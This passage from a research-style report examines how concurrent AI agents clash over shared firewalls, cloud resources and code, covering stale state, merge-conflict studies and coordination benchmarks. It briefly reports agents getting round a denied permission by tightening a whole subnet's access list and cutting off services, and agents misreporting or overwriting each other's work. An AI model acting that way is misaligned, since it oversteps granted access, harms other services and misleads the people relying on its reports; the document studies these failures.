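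Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested how well agents handle information that has gone out of date. They had models book clinic appointments in a simulated workplace, and changed a session's location after the agent had seen it. With no notice of the change, Claude Opus 5 got 0 of 16 bookings right. A reminder to check the source, with a link to it, raised this to 2, and displaying the current location raised it to 15. But when the same model approved insurance claims while a policy limit changed, it reread the policy unprompted and got all 10 right. The samples are too small, and the tasks too different, to give a general error rate. The clinic results suggest that a system that detects a change should send the agent the new value, because a reminder may help very little.

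An agent that pauses for a long time is more likely to act on outdated information. Mozafari (2026), in *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION*, describes an agent that collects evidence about a supplier, saves it and waits for a person's approval. Meanwhile, the company publishes a stricter policy and changes what a risk score means. The agent resumes with evidence gathered under the old rules, and every call succeeds, so no failed call reveals the mismatch. Mozafari also examined 100 popular public codebases that use LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Of the 54 that save sessions to resume later, four combined the saved state with prompts, tools or other resources that could change in the meantime, with no visible safeguard. The audit shows that the conditions for this fault exist in real code, but not that the fault has occurred.

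### New plans after a rejection

After an error, a script usually repeats the operation or stops. An agent reads the error message and may look for another way to reach the same goal. Suppose a security agent lacks permission to change a firewall rule but can set the access list for the whole subnet. It might make that list stricter instead and cut off four other services.

Error messages often don't identify the cause. According to Li and colleagues, a cloud call may be rejected because of outdated information, a hidden dependency, an exhausted quota or another operation in progress. Sometimes the operation has succeeded and only the reply is missing. Conventional programs can attach a unique key to a request so that the provider ignores a repeat, but this works best if the repeat is identical, and Mraz and colleagues point out that running an agent's task again produces different output.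 An agent that requested a machine called "web-2" and received a timeout may request "web-new" on its second attempt. If the first request succeeded, the customer pays for both machines. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a wrapper that first checks whether the operation has already taken effect, and found that it improved reliability without changing the model.

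Agents don't always make a new plan when they should. In *STT-Arena*, Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models 227 tasks in which a change partway through made the original plan unworkable. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39% of them. One recurring failure was continuing to act on outdated information. Newer models may do better, but engineers who design shared systems can't currently rely on an agent either to retry exactly the same action or to revise its plan sensibly.

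### Guesses about unexplained changes

When actual state differs from declared state, Terraform proposes to remove the difference, whatever caused it. An agent that finds a firewall rule missing will often try to explain why. A colleague may have deleted the rule by mistake, an intruder may have removed it, a temporary permission may have expired, or the security team may have removed it on purpose. These explanations call for different responses, but the agent cannot tell from the firewall's state alone which one is correct.

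In the tests by Hui and colleagues, agents also repeatedly misdiagnosed the change. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents with incompatible instructions quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Logs can narrow the possibilities because they show which identity made a call and when. But they rarely record the purpose, and they don't distinguish between sessions that share a credential. A stated purpose can also mislead an agent, as CyberBot II's edit summaries might well have done.

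### Copies that choose alike

Copies of a script behave alike, so engineers add random delays to keep a thousand clients from all retrying in the same second. Similarity between agents is harder to anticipate because nobody programmed the particular choice. Anthropic found that agents with the same model and similar contexts often made the same decision, down to the names of their branches, even when they had a huge range of options. When it asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a compiler or a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light), although they could talk to each other. In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

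Anthropic expects more variety among agents outside the laboratory, where they have different histories and come from different vendors, but a company that buys one product for twelve teams gives up some of that variety. If a shared database slows down, its twelve DevOps sessions may each decide to restart it. The company should also be cautious about treating one copy's approval of another's work as an independent review, because both may make the same mistake.

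### A constructed example: one port and three agents

In this invented example, an online shop keeps its firewall configuration as a single object with a version number. Port 8080 is open to the internet. An outside monitoring service uses it to check the shop's health, but it also leads to an administration page that should never have been public. Three agents work in the shop's account for different principals, and each can change the firewall without approval. The security agent scans the account every 30 minutes.

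| Time | Event | Firewall afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The coding agent reads the configuration and starts on a feature that needs port 9443 | Version 12: 8080 open |
| 09:10 | The security agent reads version 12, finds the public administration page and closes port 8080 | Version 13: 8080 closed |
| 09:12 | The health check fails | Unchanged |
| 09:15 | The DevOps agent reads version 13 and reopens port 8080 | Version 14: 8080 open |
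| 09:40 | The security agent reads version 14 and closes port 8080 | Version 15: 8080 closed |
| 09:42 | The coding agent merges its file, and the pipeline sends the complete configuration, with both ports open, based on version 12 | Unchanged: the version check rejects the write |
| 09:45 | The DevOps agent reads version 15 and reopens port 8080 | Version 16: 8080 open |
| 09:50 | The coding agent reads version 16 and adds port 9443 | Version 17: both open |
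| 10:10 | The security agent reads version 17 and closes port 8080 | Version 18: only 9443 open |
| 10:15 | The DevOps agent reads version 18 and reopens port 8080 | Version 19: both open |

Each agent acts reasonably on what it has seen. The security agent finds that the administration page is exposed. The DevOps agent finds a failure that began just after a rule disappeared, and guesses that someone removed the rule by mistake. At 09:42 the coding agent is still working from a reading taken at 09:00. If the pattern continues, the administration page will be public for 25 minutes of every half-hour, and the monitoring service won't be able to reach the shop for the other five.

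At 09:42 the version check prevents a lost update. Without it, the pipeline would have reopened port 8080 because the coding agent's file still contained the old setting. The coding agent then rereads the configuration, and its new port survives every later change. All the other writes also use the latest version, so no agent erases a change it hasn't seen.

Port 8080 keeps opening and closing because the security agent closes it whenever it is open and the DevOps agent opens it whenever it is closed. No state of the port satisfies both agents, so taking turns correctly can't settle the conflict. A version check prevents lost updates, but it does not reconcile the agents' incompatible goals.

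Other conventional mechanisms fare as follows:

| Mechanism | Coding agent's outdated write | Security and DevOps agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lock during each write | Goes through, because the agent read the configuration before taking the lock | Continue, because they write at different times |
| Lock for a whole session | Can't happen, but the page stays public until the coding agent finishes | Stop only while one of them holds the lock |
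| Field ownership | Produces a conflict that names the current owner of the port setting | Stop, unless one of them forces its value |
| Reconciliation with the repository | Takes effect and reopens port 8080 | Gain a third participant, which also reopens the port |
| Merge queue | Passes, unless a test examines the live firewall | Continue, because they bypass the repository |
| Code owner's approval | Stops if the owner knows about the closure | Continue, because they bypass the repository |
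| Change window | Waits for the agreed hours | Continue if urgent repairs are exempt |

Field ownership helps more than most of these, because the DevOps agent receives an error with the security agent's name in it. But the error doesn't include the reason the port is closed. The DevOps agent still has to choose between forcing its value and leaving the health check broken.

Asking a person to approve each change may not help much either. AWS DevOps Agent requires this approval, so at 09:15 an operator would see a request to restore a rule that had worked until five minutes earlier. Unless the request mentioned the security finding, many operators would probably approve it.

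### How much databases have already solved

Databases have handled many simultaneous clients for decades, and much of the theory behind them also applies to agents. Its central standard is serializability, which requires that running several transactions at once gives the same result as running them one after another in some order. The canary failed this test because either order would have given it the repaired version.

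Some semantic conflicts that Git misses are instances of write skew, a known database anomaly. In an example from Mraz and colleagues, one agent deletes a definition because it finds no uses of it, while another agent sees the definition and adds a use.

Agents need this protection as much as other programs do. In *S-Bus*, four agents wrote to one shared value with no check on overwriting, and all 20 trials silently lost writes. When Mraz and colleagues ran the Django task with agents working one at a time, the agents made no errors. Running them in parallel, with only the planned order of tasks enforced, took about 40% less time but produced overwritten files and stale reads. The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planner to find the dependencies it had missed. The new plan succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as working one at a time. This was a single task with five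 runs per setting, but database theory predicts this kind of error, and ordering the conflicting work fixed it.

The classical methods have more overhead when agents use them. Lyu and colleagues tested agents on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, with ten trials per pair. When agents held locks until they finished, they deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial and were only 1.04 times as fast as agents working in sequence. Optimistic control, which restarted an agent after a conflict, was slower than working in sequence and raised the token cost by 83%. The agents read so widely that another agent's change often affected something they had read, and each restart discarded long stretches of model output. Atomic changes, which take effect completely or not at all, are also harder to guarantee. A database can discard an unfinished transaction, but an agent changing a live cluster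 has no private copy to work on, and an email it sends can't be recalled.

A database's guarantees also cover only the data it manages. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that relies on stock levels, a supplier's certificate, a spending policy and a manager's approval. If the issuer revokes the certificate while the agent is still working, the database can accept the order anyway, because none of its own records has changed. He and Yu propose recording every such input and checking it repeatedly until the order is final. This extends isolation to more kinds of information but requires more engineering.

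Serializability doesn't determine which intent should win. The writes to port 8080 are serializable, since they happen one at a time and each starts from the result of the last. By that standard, the port can correctly end up either open, as it would if the DevOps agent went last, or closed.

Lyu and colleagues discuss a related case in which two agents each set their own number to half of the other's. If each receives a notice whenever the other's number changes, neither ever finishes. Lyu and colleagues solve this by fixing the agents' order before they start, so that notices go only from earlier agents to later ones. A fixed order could also settle the conflict over the port if it applied to every later scan, but an arbitrary order might leave the administration page public. Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that each agent starts from a state in which it can succeed, whatever the order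 of the tasks. They classify a failure outside this assumption as "one of specification, not of concurrency".

That classification is fair, because databases were never meant to determine whether a company should put security before monitoring. Conventional programs have the same problem, as Strimzi's endless updates and the conflict between Mathbot and FrescoBot show. The company can name an owner for the firewall or rule that security fixes take priority. It could also open port 8080 only to the monitoring service's addresses. This would satisfy both principals, but neither agent's instructions mention it, and it is obvious only to someone who knows the reasons behind both sets of instructions.

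### What agents can do that scripts cannot

An agent is better able than a script to find such an answer. A reconciliation loop keeps no record of earlier passes, so it can reverse the same change repeatedly without detecting a pattern. At 09:45 the DevOps agent could read the log and see that the same identity had closed the port at 09:10 and 09:40. It could infer that this was a scheduled process rather than a mistake, look for the security agent's finding, and propose the narrower rule to the engineer on call.

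CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues' system, uses this ability. It notifies an agent when another agent's change may affect something the first has read, and lets the notified agent judge whether its plan still holds. In the canary case, the second agent received such a notice, reread the service's version and corrected only that part of the canary. It finished 6.4 seconds after the change that triggered the notice, compared with about 29 seconds for starting over. Agents misjudged the relevance of a notice in five of 100 trials. They ran on DeepSeek v4 flash, a cheap model, so stronger models might do better. But the canary's two tasks were compatible, and the agent only had to correct a fact. Giving up a goal because another principal wants something else may be harder.

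When Anthropic gave agents incompatible instructions in experiments, some recognised that the others were following different orders, stopped interfering and asked for a human to intervene, though often only after they had done damage.

How well this works depends on what the agents record for each other. If the log shows only that a service account changed a rule, the DevOps agent can detect the pattern but can't weigh the reason for the change, and may not know whom to ask. With a short note that the port exposed an administration page, and the name of the responsible team, it could work out the narrower rule. It would still need instructions for what to do until someone replies, because in the meantime either the page is public or the health check fails.

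## What public repositories show about concurrent agents

Public repositories on GitHub record which agents had changes waiting at the same time, so researchers can measure how often those changes clash in ordinary projects. Most of this research uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by coding agents. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes 932,791 pull requests by OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, from 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), the dataset identifies an agent's work by its bot account, labels the product attaches, or traces in the commit data. AIDev misses work that a developer produces with an agent on a laptop and submits without any of these signs.

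Researchers usually use a subset of 33,596 requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). Codex wrote almost two-thirds of these requests and Claude Code only 459. The data end four months before Amazon introduced its coding, DevOps and security agents, so they cover an early generation of products, and current agents may conflict more or less often.

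### Three layers of conflict

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, distinguish textual, build and semantic conflicts. The following function from an online shop can illustrate all three. It charges $4.99 for delivery unless the order comes to at least $50:

```java
int deliveryFee(int cents) {
    if (cents >= 5000) return 0;
    return 499;
}
```

A textual conflict arises if one agent raises the fee and another lowers it, because both edit the same line:

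```java
return 599;   // first agent
return 399;   // second agent
```

A build conflict passes Git's check, but the merged program doesn't compile. Suppose the first agent makes the fee depend on the destination and updates every existing call, while the second agent adds a new page that uses the function in its old form:

```java
int deliveryFee(int cents, String country)   // first agent
int fee = deliveryFee(4200);                 // second agent
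```

Each branch compiles on its own, but after the merge the compiler rejects the new page's call because it lacks a country. The earlier example of renaming "price" to "net_price" would also be a build conflict in a compiled language. *Combining Example-Based and Rule-Based Program Transformations to Resolve Build Conflicts* (2025) cites two studies of software projects that each traced most build conflicts to one branch removing or changing something that the other still uses.

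In a semantic conflict, the merged program compiles but behaves wrongly. Here the first agent switches the function from cents to whole dollars and again updates every existing call:

```java
int deliveryFee(int dollars) {
    if (dollars >= 50) return 0;
    return 499;
}
```

The second agent's page still calls `deliveryFee(4200)` for a $42 order. The compiler accepts this because the amounts in cents and dollars are both whole numbers. The function treats the order as $4,200, so the customer pays nothing for delivery.

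*Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts* (Shen, 2021) examined 204 conflicts in 15 open-source repositories and found that build and semantic conflicts were harder to detect than textual ones. The large studies of agents measure only textual conflicts, because Git can test for these without setting up each project's compiler, databases and tests. A merge that these studies count as clean may still produce a broken program.

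### How often requests overlap

Xu and colleagues counted two pull requests as overlapping if both were open at the same time. By this definition, 40.2% of the 2,807 repositories had at least one overlapping pair of agent pull requests, and 79.4% of the requests overlapped with another. Many repositories had only one agent request and so couldn't have an overlap. Among the 1,574 with two or more, 72% had an overlap.

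These figures describe changes waiting to merge, which is the right thing to count for merge conflicts, but they don't show that two agents were running at once. An agent may have finished its session days before a reviewer looked at the result, and a pull request that nobody closed counts as open until the end of the data.

Of the 580,913 overlapping pairs, only 0.5% combined two different products. This share understates mixed use, because pairs multiply quickly in busy repositories. A repository with 1,000 requests open at once contributes 499,500 pairs, and ten repositories supplied 91.4% of all pairs. An overlap between products occurred in 122 repositories, which is 4.3% of the whole set but 10.8% of those with any overlap. Xu and colleagues add that AIDev's creators collected each product's requests separately, and that few projects used several vendors at the time.

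Two requests from the same product can have different principals. Ten overlapping Codex requests might come from one developer who started ten sessions, or from ten developers who didn't know about each other. Xu and colleagues classified pairs of requests by product, not by developer, so their results don't separate these cases.

### Replaying the merges

To find out how many overlapping pairs would conflict, Xu and colleagues selected 625 pairs in which both requests came from the same product and 122 in which they came from different products, with at most one pair per repository in each group. For each pair, their program downloaded the final commit of both requests and attempted a three-way merge in Git. It could not test 31 of the 747 pairs, mostly because someone had deleted the commits.

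Of the 601 usable pairs from one product, 119 conflicted (19.8%, 95% confidence interval 16.8% to 23.2%). Of the 115 from two products, 48 conflicted (41.7%, 95% confidence interval 33.1% to 50.9%). Each repository counts once within its group, so a project with few requests has as much weight as one with thousands. The rate across all 580,913 pairs could therefore be quite different, although Xu and colleagues suggest it would also be near 20%.

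The 167 conflicting pairs had conflicts in 1,646 files. In 57.6% of these files, both sides had changed the same passage. In 26.8%, one side had edited a file that the other had deleted, and in 15.1%, both had created a file with the same name but different contents. Source code made up 84.4% of the files. Because a few very large conflicts can dominate a count of files, the results can also be counted by pair: 66.5% of the pairs had conflicts in source code, and 19.2% in a file that lists the outside packages a project needs.

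In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) compared the files changed by the two requests in each conflict. In 79 of the 167 conflicts (47.3%), the requests had no changed file in common. This casts doubt on the earlier interpretation by Xu and colleagues that the deletions were a sign that uncoordinated agents often disagree about whether a file should exist.

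Such conflicts come from the branches' histories. Suppose agent A starts a branch on Monday and edits `cart.js`. On Tuesday, a colleague merges a complete rewrite of that file into main. On Wednesday, agent B starts a branch from the new main version and edits only `search.js`. The last version both branches share is Monday's, so Git treats the colleague's rewrite as one of B's changes. Merging the two branches then causes a conflict in `cart.js`, which B never edited.

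To check this explanation, Subramanian and colleagues tried to apply each request's own changes directly to the shared version and merge them again. They managed this for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 merged cleanly. In cases like the example, agent A's request would probably conflict with the main branch even without agent B. The researchers couldn't test this because their data didn't include the state of the main branch at the time.

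Only 88 of the 715 pairs with complete file lists (12.3%) both conflicted and had a changed file in common. This figure is a better measure of how often two agents' own edits collide than the headline rates are, though the sample deliberately includes a much higher share of pairs from different products than the population does. The remaining conflicts still take time to resolve, but a developer could have found many of them earlier by updating an old branch.

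### Conflicts between different products

The gap between 19.8% and 41.7% seems to suggest that agents from different vendors work together badly. But the two groups of pairs came largely from different repositories, and a project where people use several products may simply be busier or harder to divide. Subramanian and colleagues therefore looked at 60 repositories that had a usable pair of each kind. Their results imply the following counts:

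| | Pair from two products conflicts | Pair from two products merges cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| **Pair from one product conflicts** | 11 | 6 |
| **Pair from one product merges cleanly** | 15 | 28 |

In these repositories, 28.3% of pairs from one product conflicted, compared with 43.3% of pairs from two products. The 28.3% is well above the 19.8% in the full sample, so conflicts were more common in these projects even when only one product was involved.

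In 39 of the repositories, both pairs had the same outcome, so these repositories don't help determine whether the two kinds of pair differ. In 15 of the other 21, only the mixed pair conflicted, and in the remaining 6, only the single-product pair did. If mixing products had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time (p = 0.078), which is above the usual 5% threshold.

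The researchers also checked whether some products were simply more prone to conflict. They used each product's conflict rate with itself to calculate that 37.4% of the mixed pairs should conflict, not far below the 41.7% observed. They concluded that the data do not establish that mixing vendors increases conflicts. Sixty repositories are too few to rule out a moderate increase, but the 41.7% figure is not a good reason for a company to standardise on one vendor.

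### From pairs to whole repositories

The conflict rate per pair understates how likely a conflict is when many requests are open. Five open requests form ten pairs. If each pair had a 19.8% chance of conflict and the pairs were independent, the chance of at least one conflict would be about 89% (1 − 0.802¹⁰).

However, the pairs aren't independent, because each request belongs to four of them. If one agent renames a function throughout the project, its request may conflict with all four others, causing four conflicts at once. Suppose 49.5% of groups of five contain one request that conflicts with the other four, and the remaining groups have no conflicts. The average rate per pair is still 19.8% (0.495 × 0.4), but the chance of any conflict in a group is 49.5% instead of 89%. An old branch has the same effect if it conflicts with every newer one.

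Repositories also differ in how often agents' changes overlap. In a project with separate modules, five agents may rarely edit the same file, while in a small application almost every feature may require changes to one shared file. The replay sample has at most one pair of each kind per repository, so it can't show how conflicts cluster within a project. The 89% figure illustrates how quickly risk can grow with the number of requests, but it isn't a forecast for any particular team.

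### Conflicts with the base branch

*AgenticFlict*, a much larger study by Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), found conflicts in 27.67% of the agent requests that could be tested (29,609 of 107,026). The researchers merged each request with its base branch, the branch it was meant to join. They used the current base branch for open requests, and for closed ones they reconstructed the base branch as it stood at closure.

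Unlike the replay of pairs, this rate counts conflicts with changes already in the base branch, which a person, a conventional bot or another agent may have written. A lone agent in a busy human team could therefore produce such conflicts, while two agents with incompatible open pull requests would produce none until somebody merged one of them.

Ogenrwot and Businge also excluded every merged request from the sample, because Git doesn't preserve conflicts that someone resolved before the merge. (Xu and colleagues mistakenly describe the study as covering every agent request.) The remaining requests include many that reviewers rejected or forgot, and a forgotten branch grows more out of date as the project changes. The conflicting requests make up about 3% of all 932,791 requests in AIDev, although this figure misses conflicts that developers resolved before merging.

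A merge conflict may develop because a pull request was neglected, and it may also be a reason for rejecting the request. Ogenrwot and Businge cite a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which merge conflicts accounted for only about 1.1% of agents' rejected pull requests.

Their data are more useful for comparing requests. Of the smallest requests, which typically changed two lines, 9.9% conflicted. The rate rose to nearly 30% at around 25 lines and levelled off at 32% to 33% for medium-sized requests. Conflict rates also varied by product, from about 15% for Copilot to about 32% for Codex. Ogenrwot and Businge regard this as a sign that the products behave differently, but they didn't adjust for the size of the requests or for how long people left them open.

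### The missing human baseline

None of these rates shows whether agents' changes conflict more often than people's. That would require replaying merges between pairs of human pull requests from the same repositories and months, and no published study appears to have done this. Ogenrwot and Businge plan to add human pull requests to their dataset. The first release of AIDev, described in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), already included 6,628 human pull requests from popular repositories, so a comparison should be feasible.

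The nearest equivalent is probably *How do Multiple Pull Requests Change the Same Code* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a study of 60 popular Java repositories in 2017. In 45 of them, more than 31% of pull requests changed the same lines as another developer's request during an overlapping period. This figure counts requests rather than pairs, and the researchers compared the edited lines without attempting a merge. Still, it shows that overlapping edits were common in large projects before coding agents arrived.

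*ConE* (Maddila, Nagappan and colleagues, 2021) examined half a year of bug-fix requests in six large repositories at Microsoft. Of the files involved, 39.1% had been in two or more active requests at once. These files were also more likely to appear in later bug fixes. This suggests that concurrent editing may do harm that Git does not detect, though busy or complicated files could be prone to both overlaps and bugs.

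Other human figures vary too widely to serve as a baseline. Ogenrwot and Businge cite research on 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work. The similarity to the 19.8% for pairs of agent requests means little, because developers actually carried out the Java merges, while the replay combined requests that nobody may have intended to merge together. *Can Program Synthesis be Used to Learn Merge Conflict Resolutions?* (2021) reports that 80.4% of merges conflicted in a Microsoft Edge repository that regularly took in changes from a separate main branch.

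### Duplicated work and cloud changes

Agents can also waste effort by doing the same task twice, which may not cause a textual conflict. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of overlapping requests with nearly identical titles, and 79.6% of those pairs had no changed files in common. Similar titles don't prove that the tasks were the same, but the result suggests that a search for shared files would miss much of the duplication. Across all 577,045 pairs with available file lists, only 7.38% had any file in common, and a third of those shared only files such as documentation and configuration.

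Duplication may also affect more pull requests than textual conflict does. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Alam and colleagues, who found that agents' pull requests most often went unmerged because tests failed or another pull request had already resolved the issue. Sarkar (2026) points out in *Before the Pull Request* that an agent that abandons duplicate work before submitting it leaves no pull request on GitHub, and that when two agents race to finish a task, the history may show only the winner. Sarkar has built a tool that records what agents do before they submit a pull request, but so far has tested it only with scripted agents on artificial tasks.

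Pull requests offer even less evidence about DevOps and security agents. The five products in AIDev are coding agents, and although *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* examines their security-related requests, it doesn't cover agents that scan a running system or repair it directly. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares agents' changes to infrastructure files with 199,343 human requests, by how often people merged them and how often they contained "smells", or signs of poor design. But a merged file that opens a port doesn't show whether anyone applied it to a live account, or whether a security agent later closed the port.

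## Experiments with agents whose coding tasks are compatible

Agents' changes sometimes clash in public repositories, but nobody knows whether both tasks could have succeeded together, so it is unclear whether better coordination would have helped. In an experiment, researchers can choose pairs of tasks for which they already have a joint solution. This excludes incompatible tasks, such as those in Anthropic's test, where three agents had to translate one program into different languages. If a single agent can complete both tasks and two agents usually can't, poor coordination is the likely reason.

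### Two requests for the same code

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who each give a request to their own agent without knowing about the other. Its benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 instances from 11 open-source projects. Each instance pairs a task from SWE-Bench Pro, an existing set of programming problems from real projects, with a new request that involves the same code. Agents solve an instance only if the final program satisfies both requests.

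In the 70 "complementary" instances, two changes have to fit together. One example comes from Vuls, a program that identifies devices and looks up their known vulnerabilities. Agent A must make it recognise a type of network switch and output a standard name for the hardware. Agent B must make it use that hardware name to choose names for the switch's software, which would otherwise be wrong. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked without knowing about each other, agent B wrote its own code to produce the hardware name, which clashed with agent A's code.

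The 85 "contradictory" instances require changes to the same code that Git can't combine. The term is misleading, because a joint solution always exists. For example, Ansible, a tool for configuring machines, has a function that checks whether a piece of text is a valid variable name. Request A is to reject accented letters and reserved words such as `True`. Request B is to add an option that accepts dotted names such as `foo.bar`. Agent A rewrote the function's rules without adding the option, and agent B added the option to the old rules. Each version passed its own tests, but Git reported a conflict. A simplified joint solution uses both:

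```python
def isidentifier(name, allow_dotted=False):           # request B
    if allow_dotted and "." in name:                  # request B
        return all(isidentifier(p) for p in name.split("."))
    return (name.isascii() and name.isidentifier()    # request A
            and not keyword.iskeyword(name))
```

The researchers tested every instance before using it. For a contradictory instance, each reference solution had to pass its own tests, both simple ways of combining the two solutions had to fail, and a specially written joint solution had to pass. For a complementary instance, each solution alone had to fail a test of the combined behaviour, and the two together had to pass it. The researchers wrote 27 instances by hand and reviewed each of the other 128, which GPT 5.6 Sol generated from those examples.

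The researchers chose tasks that interact, so the results show how agents handle such tasks but not how often these tasks come up in real work.

### One agent compared with two

Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary instances. The costs below are based on the tokens (pieces of text) that the model read and wrote, weighted roughly by price, and are given relative to the cost of one agent doing both tasks.

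| Arrangement | Contradictory: solved | Cost | Complementary: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |
| Simultaneous, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Simultaneous, aware, no messages | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
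| Simultaneous, free messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Simultaneous, messages at set points | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Simultaneous, messages and the other's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

The success rates for simultaneous work are generous because the researchers combined the two changes in three ways, one using a small model to resolve conflicts, and counted a success if any of the three worked.

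The agents' programming ability explains little of the drop on contradictory instances. When the agents were unaware of each other, agent A's change passed its own tests in 68% of instances and agent B's in 92%. In another experiment, agents could run the tests while they worked. Both individual rates rose to 98%, but the combined program worked in only 38% of instances. A single agent with the same tests solved 98%.

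Mediratta and colleagues saw the same pattern in three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) as in Claude. They ran each model in two harnesses on all 155 instances. On average, one agent solved 60% of contradictory instances and 72% of complementary ones, while two agents unaware of each other solved 19% and 53%.

### Taking turns

Letting the second agent start from the first one's finished code recovered most of the loss and used almost no extra tokens. With the open-weight models, this worked about as well as giving both requests to one agent. Giving each agent a second turn used considerably more tokens without a clear benefit.

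Mediratta and colleagues consider turn-taking impractical for hundreds of developers, because each agent would have to wait for all the others. Only agents whose tasks interact would need to wait, but an agent often doesn't know in advance which files it will change. The experiment also measured token use rather than hours, so it doesn't show how much time agents lose by taking turns.

When the second agent could see the history of edits, it overwrote the first agent's work in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% when it couldn't. The researchers had expected the history to help preserve more of that work, but the second agent often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at its own task and replaced them. The history identified the edits as another agent's work, but the second agent had never seen the request behind them.

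### Why messages helped so little

Telling agents that another agent was at work had no statistically clear effect on Claude's results. Letting them exchange messages produced small gains at best. In the most successful version, each agent had its own inbox and stopped to compare plans at set points. These agents solved 32% of contradictory instances, significantly more than unaware agents did, but this setup cost 2.23 times as much as one agent doing both tasks.

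In 88% of contradictory instances, the agents discussed the code that both had to change, and in 59% they agreed on specific names, the form of an interface or who would edit what. But recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and they read only a little over a fifth before their first edit. More than a quarter of the messages arrived after the recipient had finished. Agents had to run a command to see new messages, and most did so only near the start and end of their work.

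In 61% of the contradictory runs where the agents reached a clear agreement, their changes still conflicted in Git. Sometimes both agents implemented the agreed design in the same function but used different variable names or quotation marks. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other.

Agents did much better when they also received the text of each other's request. They then assigned an owner to the disputed code in 85% of contradictory runs, and conflicts fell from about two-thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time and those without one 29%, although the 29% appears to come from only about seven runs. In 15% of runs, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew, so there was little collaboration.

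Some of the improvement in this version of the experiment may come from a better explanation of the task or more timely replies, rather than from agents knowing each other's intent. Unlike the ordinary messaging prompts, the prompt in this version included a warning that both requests had to work after a merge and a command that waited up to 90 seconds for a reply.

### CooperBench

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with earlier models. In each of the 652 tasks, two agents must add different features to the same version of an open-source library. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, and the researchers confirmed that a single program could include both. The researchers' own separate solutions to the two features conflict in 77.3% of the tasks. Unlike the unaware agents in ParallACT, these agents know they have a partner and have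 instructions to avoid conflicts by agreeing on files and line numbers.

GPT-5 completed both features in 315 tasks (48%) working alone, and in 183 (28%) when two copies shared the work. The number of tasks completed fell from 307 to 168 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 236 to 91 for MiniMax-M2. In a test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each extra agent brings another feature that has to work. If every feature had the same independent chance of success, the rate for two agents would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The observed rates were lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

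Messages between agents made no significant difference to overall success. With an ordinary Git merge, they raised GPT-5's success rate from 14% to 20%, because agents that shared line numbers avoided some overlapping edits. After the researchers applied automatic conflict resolution, the rate was 28% with or without messages, because the messages had mainly prevented conflicts that software could resolve.

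In one failure, two agents were extending a function that groups items in a list. One was adding an option to distinguish capital from lowercase letters, and the other an option to reverse the order. They exchanged more than 3,000 words in ten messages and agreed on who would edit which lines, but never settled whether the function should distinguish capitals by default. It should not have, but the second agent reported that it had made this the default. Khatua and colleagues describe this as successful spatial coordination without semantic coordination, meaning that the agents agreed on where to edit but not on what the code should do.

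The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find the main cause of each. In 42%, one agent had explained its plans clearly, but the other worked as if those plans would not be carried out. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26%, communication broke down, for example because a question went unanswered. An agent usually couldn't check whether its partner had kept a promise, because the partner's changes were on a separate branch.

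In CooperBench, the software inserted each message into the recipient's next prompt, so agents couldn't forget to check for messages, but they still ignored or contradicted what they had read. ParallACT's newer agents wrote more useful messages but often read each other's too late. Automatic delivery would probably help them, but only if they acted on what they read.

The size of the loss varied with the tasks. In CooperBench, a pair of GPT-5 agents succeeded about 58% as often as one agent. In ParallACT, Claude Opus 4.8 agents with messages at set points succeeded about 35% as often as one agent on contradictory instances and 83% as often on complementary ones. The models and tasks differ too much for these figures to show whether agents are improving. Neither benchmark tested people on the same tasks, although Khatua and colleagues contrast their agents with human teams, which they expect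 to benefit from more members.

### A later test with a lead agent

In June 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quoted Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, as putting the loss from pairing the best coding agents at nearly half their capability. However, results that CooperBench (2026), the project's own site, had published a week earlier suggest a much smaller loss for a newer model, GPT-5.5:

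| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 362 of 652 (56%) | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents sharing a Git repository | 329 of 645 (51%) | 3 min 26 s |
| Lead and member with shared notes and task list | 390 of 636 (61%) | 4 min 23 s |

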